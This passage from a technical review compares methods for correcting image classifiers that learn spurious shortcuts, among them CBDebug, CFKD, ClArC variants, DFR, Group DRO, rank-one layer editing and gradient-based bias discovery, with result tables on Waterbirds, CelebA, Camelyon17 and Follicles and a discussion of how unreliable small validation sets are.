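
Suppose there are equally many waterbirds and landbirds, and 95% of each appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled data, so $\eta$ is about 0.91 and their weight is 10. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the original data, and their weight is about 0.53. After weighting, the two groups have the same total weight. The method accepts continuous scores, so it doesn't need a cut-off for "contains water".

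Images with low weights are more likely to receive an added concept. For Post-hoc CBM, the program blends in a generated picture of the concept, such as bamboo behind a waterbird on water. PIP-Net, the other model tested, uses recurring image patches as concepts, so the program pastes such patches into the image.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for these models. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the animal correlates with whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

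| Revision | PIP-Net: Waterbirds | PIP-Net: MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM: Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM: MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases. The largest gain, for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across sessions. In that case, weighting without added concepts did slightly better on average.

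This approach requires much less annotation than labelling images. Post-hoc CBM used roughly 10 to 30 concepts and PIP-Net roughly 100 to 200, and the expert gives one yes-or-no answer for each. For PIP-Net, the expert looks at ten example patches per concept and recognises what they have in common. However, each answer applies to every class in the task, so the expert cannot forbid digits for fish while allowing them for clocks.

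Six computer science graduate students, none of them specialists in birds or medicine, gave this feedback. They agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's concepts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of the concepts described in words. A phrase such as "tree-clinging-like body" could refer to a bird's shape or to the tree behind it, and the name doesn't show which of these the model responds to.

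Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo judge which of the written concepts were spurious. It marked more than the students did, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 58.3%. On ISIC skin images, AUROC rose from 39.3% to 58.0%, only slightly better than chance.

CBDebug takes its image labels from the biased model, and no one reviews them. If the score for "water" is also high for blue feathers, CBDebug will weight images of blue birds as if they showed water, and the expert who marked "water" as spurious would have no chance to notice. Showing the expert the highest-scoring images for each marked concept, as in Pahde and colleagues' loop, would reveal such errors but require some extra inspection.

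## Comparisons with scarce labels and few counterexamples

The Waterbirds validation set has enough counterexamples to refit a classifier's last layer and check the result, but a clinic with a few hundred images might have only two counterexamples. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five revision methods under similar conditions. They re-implemented P-ClArC, RR-ClArC, DFR and Group DRO, along with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates its own counterexamples.

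### Five datasets and two kinds of label

Each dataset has two classes and one spurious feature:

- Squares consists of artificial images of a small square. The task is to tell whether the square is bright or dark, and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- Smiling uses CelebA portraits with a watermark whose opacity correlates with whether the person smiles.
- Blond uses CelebA portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender.
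- Camelyon17 contains the tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts, and the task is to find cancer.
- Follicles shows egg follicles from rats at two stages of growth. The valid feature is the number of cell layers around the egg, but older follicles also tend to be larger.

For the first four datasets, the team drew 800 training and 200 validation images in two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of the images, so the four groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the data. In the asymmetric version, the feature is evenly split in one class and strongly skewed in the other, which gives groups of 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%. In both versions, each 1% group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles is too small to resample, so the team used all 1,507 of its images, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

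They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset and kept the version with the best ordinary validation accuracy. On symmetric Squares, this network correctly classified every training image and 97.5% of the validation images. On test images with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in the worst group.

Every method except CFKD needs sample-level labels. The team ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps.

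### How CFKD creates counterexamples

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method while studying follicles. Their heatmaps showed neither the expected attention to cell layers nor what the network used instead. The team then used a program to alter images until a classifier changed its prediction. To turn a young follicle into an older one, the program enlarged it, which exposed size as the shortcut.

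An image altered in this way is called a counterfactual. In the version that Delzer and Bender tested, CFKD works as follows:

1. Train an image generator on the biased training images.
2. Use the generator to change each image as little as possible until the network predicts the other class. The generator keeps the result realistic, because invisible noise could otherwise flip the prediction.
3. Show the original and the altered image to a teacher, who decides whether the class has really changed.
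4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Fine-tune the network on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the program erases the plaster beside a harmless mole, and the network then changes its prediction to "malignant". The teacher still sees a harmless mole, so the image joins the training data as a benign example without a plaster. The program might also add a plaster to an image of a melanoma, producing the malignant counterexample that the ISIC collection lacks. The 2023 version also kept images whose true class had changed, but these mostly enlarge groups that are already large.

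The teacher in CFKD only has to recognise the class, and does not need to know what the artifact is. Like A-ClArC, CFKD can work when a group is empty. However, it can require many judgements. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images, whereas labelling the artifact directly would take 1,000 decisions.

In these comparisons, an oracle replaced the human teacher. The oracle is a network trained on data with equal groups, and Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a developer who had such data should simply train on it. Using an oracle makes large experiments possible, but the results then rest on the assumption that the teacher judges altered images well. In the original follicle experiment, people judged three rounds of 100 pairs. Afterwards, the counterfactuals changed the cell layers instead of the size, but the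 team had no unbiased test set to measure the improvement.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the feedback matters. On Squares, feedback from an oracle, a person or a program with access to masks improved the network, while random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance. Random feedback also put wrong labels into the training data, so this result does not show what extra images would achieve by themselves. A better control used the same type of generator to vary images without feedback. It raised the mean of the four group accuracies from 51.1% to 54.9% on Squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on Smiling, and had no effect on the other three datasets. CFKD reached 94.5% on Squares and 79.6% on Smiling.

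How well CFKD works also depends on which program creates the counterfactuals. CFKD raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 78.7% with the program that Delzer and Bender also used, but accuracy stayed the same or fell with three alternatives.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
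|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
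| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
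| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender rank CFKD as the most consistently effective method. It had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its mean gain was 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. Its lead was much smaller for worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4% and came first in four rows, while RR-ClArC averaged 60.5% and came first in three.

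Bender is also the first author of both earlier CFKD papers, and Delzer co-wrote the second. The 2025 and 2026 papers report identical average group accuracies for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on Follicles and the symmetric datasets. The 2026 study therefore does not independently confirm the earlier results. Most of the DFR figures differ, and on Follicles DFR scored 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods on this dataset, and the tables have no error bars.

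Some corrections lowered accuracy. DFR slightly lowered average group accuracy on asymmetric Smiling and worst-group accuracy on symmetric Blond. Group DRO reduced worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling from 7.3% to 4.8%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected CFKD's counterfactuals and could not find the fault, partly because judging whether an altered tissue image shows cancer takes expert knowledge. A human teacher would have to make the same judgement for every pair.

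The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave it a balanced subset of the training images so that every method would have the same data. Except on Follicles, this subset had only 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before fine-tuning. The loss was therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning hardly changed the weights.

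They also suggest that DFR may have failed on Squares because changing only the last layer is not enough when the features are simple. CFKD's result makes this unlikely. By their description, CFKD also fine-tuned only the last layer, yet it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares, where DFR reached 52.1%, so the frozen layers must have provided the brightness of the square. DFR apparently failed because it lacked images that the network got wrong. On Follicles, it had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it achieved the best worst-group accuracy of all the methods.

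### Results with labels from SpRAy

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares and much worse elsewhere. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 unsmiling portraits to the rare group with an opaque watermark, but only six of them belonged there, out of ten real counterexamples. It produced no usable labels for Blond, where portraits often clustered by background colour, or for symmetric Camelyon17, where a black bar in a few images formed a more obvious cluster than the colour cast.

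Automatic clustering nearly always failed, so to get even these labels the team had to plot the heatmaps in two dimensions and draw the clusters by hand. They also knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same labels.

The next table uses the same format for the datasets where SpRAy gave usable labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
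|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

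Most results were worse than with true labels, and some were worse than with no correction. RR-ClArC lowered both average and worst-group accuracy on Follicles. On asymmetric Camelyon17, all four methods raised average accuracy slightly, but every method except DFR reduced worst-group accuracy.

The way the team had to choose settings probably explains some of the differences between the two tables. Wrong labels cannot explain them all, because on symmetric Squares RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, even though the two sets were nearly identical.

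### Why two validation images per group are too few

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. If a network's true accuracy in a group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 2$, this is 35 percentage points. Averaging over the four groups reduces the error, but a symmetric dataset has two rare groups. If both have a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of average group accuracy is still about $\tfrac14\sqrt{0.125 + 0.125} = 12.5$ points.

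Trying many settings makes the problem worse. A good revision that classifies 80% of each rare group correctly has only a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) of getting all four rare validation images right, and a poor one with 40% accuracy has a 2.6% chance. But if a developer tries 100 settings this poor and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 93%. Real settings tend to make similar errors, so the risk is lower than this, but it still grows as the developer tries more settings.

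If a classifier is 80% accurate on a group, a developer needs 64 images from that group to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of five percentage points. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set needs about 6,400 images to include that many.

On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy favoured applying P-ClArC after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On Follicles, where the validation set is less extreme but still small, the selected P-ClArC network used an SVM direction and scored 76.6%. The same settings with a covariance-based direction would have given 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings to tune and was affected more by this unreliable selection. Group DRO and DFR had few settings, which probably reduced the chance of selecting poor ones that happened to score well on validation.

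On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC's failure with SpRAy labels also came mainly from model selection. Among the 20 networks with the highest validation scores, the one ranked twelfth would have performed about as well as the best network trained with true labels. The noisy training labels were therefore good enough to produce an effective correction, but wrong validation labels kept that network from ranking first. A developer who can check only a few labels should start with the rare validation images.

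CFKD avoids this selection problem by using feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. The counterfactuals are made from all 200 validation images, so at a feedback accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about three points. In a 2023 experiment with brightened and darkened portraits, feedback accuracy rose along with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell. Part of CFKD's lead in the 2026 comparison may therefore come from choosing the right version of the network more reliably. An experiment could separate this effect from the rest of the lead by using the same large, balanced validation set to choose the network version for every method.

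### Editing one layer with a cleaned image

A developer who recognises the artifact may be able to remove it from an image and use the two versions to correct the classifier. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit a single layer so that it responds to the corrupted image as it does to the cleaned one. They report success with as few as one cleaned image.

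Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $k^*$ its input for the corrupted image, and $v^*$ its output for the cleaned image. For a linear layer, the edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The matrix $C$ sums the products of the layer's inputs over many images, so it records which inputs are usually large. The correction is a rank-one matrix, so it changes the layer's response along only one input direction.

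Suppose the layer has a lesion input and a plaster input, with weights $(1, 2)$. The corrupted image has inputs $(1, 1)$ and output 3, and the cleaned one has inputs $(1, 0)$ and output 1. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the edit would change the weights to $(0, 1)$. The corrupted image would then give the desired output of 1, but the lesion input would no longer affect the output. If the lesion input is typically larger, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the new weights are $(0.8, 0.2)$. The corrupted image still gives 1, and the cleaned image gives 0.8.

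Yang and colleagues argue that the edit preserves what the layer has learned if the training data included both kinds of image. The example meets this condition, but the response to the lesion still falls by a fifth.

The method also chooses the layer without a validation set. It computes how much each activation contributes to the change in output between the corrupted and the cleaned image. These contributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. The method weights the contributions by the edit direction $C^{-1}k^*$ and edits the layer with the highest score. Delzer and Bender had to search for the best layer using a handful of rare validation images, so a reliable layer score would be especially useful in their setting.

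Yang and colleagues use fine-tuning as a baseline. In one of their examples, a network with a planted trigger classified an agama lizard as a tench when the trigger was present. After the edit, the network classified the lizard correctly again. Fine-tuning can change many weights, and a single pair gives little information about which changes are harmless. A rank-one edit has far fewer ways to overfit, which is a plausible reason to prefer it when cleaned images are scarce.

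Someone still has to identify the artifact and make the cleaned copy. This is easy for a watermark and feasible for a plaster, but it is hard to say what a portrait "without gender" would look like. If plasters vary in colour and position, one pair may also represent them poorly, so the developer needs other images with plasters to test the result.

### Finding the bias without bias labels

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, address the case where nobody knows the artifact. Their method needs a held-out set with ordinary class labels and looks for the shortcut in the network's mistakes. For each class, it works as follows:

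1. Cut the images that the network assigns to the class into patches, and record their activations at a late layer.
2. Split these activations into about ten concept vectors, so that each patch is approximately a sum of concepts in non-negative amounts.
3. For each misclassified image, move the activations one step in the direction that corrects the prediction, without changing the network's weights.
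4. Record which concepts appear or disappear.

If the network misses a waterbird on land, the bird itself is already visible. What the network lacks is water, so the step should add the water concept. If the network mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, the step should remove it. The bias score of a concept is

$$S = \tfrac12\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}})$$

Here $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed images in which the step adds the concept, minus the share in which the step removes it. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the step removes the concept, minus the share in which the step adds it. If the step adds water to 16 of 20 missed waterbirds and removes it from 5 of 10 landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, with no changes in the other direction, the score is $\tfrac12(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.65$. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that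 score above 0.55, a threshold they chose using datasets with known biases.

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts mostly represented backgrounds. The average strength of their correlation with the true background labels was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, the flagged concepts matched gender much less closely, with an average correlation strength of 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts without retraining raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The CelebA concepts evidently influenced the errors even though they did not correspond closely to gender.

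A person still has to label the classes of the held-out images and should inspect the flagged concepts, which the method illustrates with the patches that activate them most strongly. As with NeuronTune, a flagged concept may be valid evidence, such as an irregular border that some melanomas lack.

The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. The uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 correctly classified every training image and 99% of the 200 validation images. A developer with only those data would have two errors from which to infer the shortcut, so they would need to collect and label images from elsewhere, such as a third hospital.
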